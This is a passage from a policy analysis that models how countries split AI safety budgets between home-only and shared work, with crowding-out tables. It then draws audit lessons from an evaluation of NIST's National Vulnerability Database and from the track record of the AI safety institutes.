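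The exact figures also depend on the assumption that home-only and shared work protect a resident equally well at the same level of spending, though the pattern across countries depends on it much less. If home-only work is twice as effective, the large country's self-interested contribution falls from 450 to 267 and the middle-sized country's falls from 50 to zero. At *w* = 0.05, the three countries would pay about 300, 70 and 5.8.

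### When others spend more

Crowding out means that a government cuts its spending because others have spent more. It is built into the rule, since *y* falls as *Y* rises. In each cell below, the first figure is for *w* = 0 and the second for *w* = 0.05.

| Others spend (*Y*) | Large country | Middle-sized country | Small country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 / 533 | 100 / 145 | 5 / 9.8 |
| 100 | 450 / 487 | 50 / 117 | 0 / 7.9 |
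| 200 | 400 / 440 | 0 / 89 | 0 / 6.0 |
| 500 | 250 / 300 | 0 / 6.5 | 0 / 0.2 |

A contributing country cuts its own spending by *s* ÷ (*s* + *k*) of a unit for each extra unit that others contribute. The cut is half a unit for any government that ignores foreigners. At *w* = 0.05, it is 0.47 of a unit for the large country, 0.28 for the middle-sized one and 0.02 for the small one.

These fractions follow from the logarithms, so an official shouldn't use them as forecasts. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or greater than one-for-one.

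A bigger problem is that each country's *y* is part of every other country's *Y*. Suppose all three live in the same world, everyone else spends 100, and *w* is 0.05. The large country pays 487, so the others now face total shared spending of 587. But the middle-sized country stops paying once *Y* reaches 523, and the small one stops at about 510. Both end up paying nothing. The small country's 7.9 was right only if the large country wasn't going to pay. (If all three governments raised *w* to slightly above 0.06, both would contribute again.)

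Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, proved that a broad class of models like this one has exactly one stable outcome. They also found that a small transfer of wealth between contributors doesn't change the total contributed. For example, if everyone else contributes 100, two self-interested countries with budgets of 1,000 and 900 contribute 333 and 233. If the richer country gives the other 50, it contributes 50 less, the other contributes 50 more, and total shared spending stays at 667.

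A gift to a country that contributes nothing to shared work can even reduce the total. If the large country ignores benefits to foreigners and gives 50 of its budget to the small one, its own contribution drops from 450 to 425. The small country spends the whole gift on its own protection, so total shared work falls by 25. The gift may still be a good use of money, because the recipient probably has weaker defences. But a donor that wants to reduce shared risk should pay for a specific piece of work rather than enlarge another government's budget.

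### What the rule leaves out

The term ln(*Y* + *y*) adds every country's spending together. This suits work where contributions add up, such as running many separate tests, but not work where the strongest or weakest effort decides the result.

For best-shot work, suppose the 100 from other countries pays for one strong programme. If the middle-sized country spends its 117 on a rival programme, the best programme in the world grows from 100 to 117, not to 217, and the benefit is about a fifth of what the rule assumes. A separate 7.9 programme in the small country would add nothing. Both countries would do better to put their money into the existing programme. For weakest-link work, the rule errs in the opposite direction. The large country could spend 487 securing its own laboratories without making anyone safer if the dangerous leak comes from somewhere else. The small country's spending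 on its own laboratory might then be the most useful shared work available, although its budget would list the money as home-only.

**Projects also have a minimum size.** If the cheapest useful project costs 9, the small country can't spend 7.9 on it and has to choose between 0 and 9. On these curves 9 is still better, but it leaves only 1 for everything at home. The obvious solution is to pool money with other countries. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposed joint funding so that members without the resources could take part in the network's working groups. Evaluators can sometimes lower the minimum too. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary of new guidance from the British institute AISI, includes French advice that evaluators with little money should start from the decision a test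 will inform, run light tests first, and go deeper only if those find something.

In the formula, an official can move money freely between uses, but real funders often can't. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), one of the Alignment Project's backers, barred its infrastructure projects from bringing spending forward between November 2023 and July 2025, even though it knew other projects were running late. UKRI underspent by £18 million as a result, according to Computer Weekly's *UK falls behind on supercomputing amid slow investment, NAO warns*, an account of a review by Britain's National Audit Office. The auditors also found that UKRI had fixed budgets before it understood the costs. One project to upgrade a research aircraft spent £46 million of its £49 million budget before UKRI decommissioned it for failing to deliver all the planned benefits.

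**A country may run out of people to hire before it runs out of money.** At the $350,000 per technical employee that IFP assumes, the large country's $487 million would pay for about 1,390 people. That is about 14 times the staff of the British institute, which The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts at roughly 100. A sensible plan would cap *y* at the amount the country can hire for and raise the cap each year. Besides pay, unstable leadership is an obstacle. The American centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

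**Secrecy lowers the benefit abroad**, which the rule can account for by replacing *w* with *p* × *w*, where *p* is the fraction of the foreign benefit that still reaches other countries. For the middle-sized country at *w* = 0.05, a *p* of 0.2 cuts shared spending from 117 to 71. At *p* = 0, the government's concern for foreigners doesn't affect the budget. Keeping a report private doesn't necessarily push *p* that low, since the developer can still fix the flaw for all its users.

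Some home defence also protects foreigners, which can change the small country's result again. Suppose its "home-only" work gives each foreigner 1% of the protection it gives a resident. At *w* = 0.05, shared spending falls from 7.9 to 6.9. If the figure is 10%, shared spending falls to zero, because the first few million spent on weak home defences achieve much more than the same money added to an existing 100. At the same 10%, the large country's shared spending falls only from 487 to 483. Patching a village clinic's computers won't come close to 10%. A laboratory that detects a new pathogen early might, and it belongs on the shared side of the budget from the start.

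### Signs that an auditor could check

Auditors can check whether the money did what the budget promised, which a formula can't do, but by late November 2026 no national audit office appeared to have published an audit of an AI safety institute. The closest case concerns the National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of software flaws run by NIST, the agency that also houses the American AI testing centre. The database is a fair comparison because an American agency pays for it and anyone can use it for free. About 300,000 people used it in the 30 days to 7 April 2026.

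The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) covers October 2023 to December 2025. The database's analysts are supposed to add details to each reported flaw, such as its severity and the products it affects, so that users know what to repair first. That work almost stopped in February 2024. The evaluation found several faults that could easily appear in AI safety spending.

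#### Missing contributions

Another American agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), provided nearly $3.8 million in fiscal 2023, about half of the database's funding, but didn't renew it the next year. NIST's contract for analysts then lapsed, and its leaders didn't move extra funds to the database until more than a month after the work had effectively stopped. The backlog of unprocessed flaws grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 by the end of 2025, although NIST had publicly promised to clear it by September 2024.

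CISA had broken no promise, since its agreement with NIST covered only one year at a time. The lost money wasn't the only cause, because NIST had known since July 2022 that it would need a new contractor. But the case suggests that an auditor of any jointly funded programme can check how much of the money partners announced has arrived, and how long the work would continue if the largest partner left.

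Governments can also fail to deliver work they have committed to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says the United States has withdrawn from joint testing commitments and calls the institutes' network "increasingly nominal" as a coordinator. The claim of withdrawal is consistent with AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which lists nine of the network's ten members, all but the United States, as participants in the third exercise. But "increasingly nominal" seems too strong, because the United States was still a member in 2026, when the network met in Seoul and finished its first guide to good evaluation practice, which builds on one of NIST's own publications.

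#### Several bodies repeating one test

In May 2024 CISA started its own programme for adding details to records of software flaws. It invited NIST to make a joint announcement, but NIST didn't take part. The two agencies used the same contractor and duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times, wasting about $200,000. For most of a year NIST wouldn't use CISA's results to cut its backlog, because its computer system couldn't show which agency had done the work.

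The waste was small compared with the $3.8 million that CISA stopped paying. Scoring a flaw twice can also be useful when the score is uncertain. Two of the inspectors' own specialists scored the same sample of 69 flaws and agreed on only 8. A planned second score could have exposed such disagreements, but the two agencies didn't coordinate their work, and NIST couldn't show the inspectors any evidence that outside scores were biased.

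AI testing has the same weakness. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up their own institutes since the network began, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. Belfield expects developers to resist repeated evaluations that produce the same evidence, and suggests that institutes specialise, for example one in interpretability and another in biological risks. An auditor who finds two institutes testing the same model for the same danger should ask whether they agreed to do so and whether anyone compared the results. If neither happened, one of the tests was probably a waste of money.

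#### Output that nobody abroad can use

A budget may still list an institute's work as shared after the institute has stopped sharing it. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the American centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they put an executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued testing internally. By November it had stopped publishing research, Associated Press reported. The halt may not have been complete at first, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June.

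The centre's $10 million appropriation stayed the same when publication stopped, so an auditor looking only at spending would have missed the change. Counting documents is also a poor test, because an institute can publish many summaries that leave out the method. Canada's institute offers a better standard in advising evaluators to state a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous biological or cyber data and details of how to defeat safeguards. An auditor could ask a competent tester abroad whether a published report contains enough to repeat the work or use the finding.

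Surveys can also show whether users still rely on the output. The inspectors surveyed cybersecurity professionals who had signed an open letter about the database, and 75% said they had relied on it less since the backlog began. People who sign a protest letter aren't typical users, but even among them, 80% still thought the database provided something unique.

#### Findings that nobody at home can act on

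A country can fund excellent work abroad and still be unable to use the results. The small country that keeps only 2.1 for home-only work is clearly at risk, but large countries have this problem too. US civilian agencies have two weeks to fix flaws that attackers are known to be using. In about a third of such cases, NIST took more than one working day to add the details the agencies needed. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* notes that the institute's findings don't bind anyone. An auditor could pick a few serious findings from the past year and trace each one to a repair, a changed rule or a decision to accept the risk.

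Safety teams can lack computing power. Britain's national supercomputer, Archer2, is due to close 13 months before its replacement starts. UKRI believes it can limit the damage to researchers, but a safety team that depended on Archer2 would need another machine for those 13 months.

Taking part in a joint project may make poorer countries appear to have capacity they lack. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each institute did in the network's three published joint tests. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 tests of AI agents, Kenyan researchers designed tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, prepared data in Kiswahili and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and no record shows Kenya running a model.

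Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding or access to models never achieved more than partial independence. Free credits from an AI company were less secure than a grant, because the company could withdraw them. The joint-testing records don't show whether Kenya could have run the 2025 tests alone. An auditor could find out by asking the institute's staff to repeat one of the tests without help from Singapore or London.
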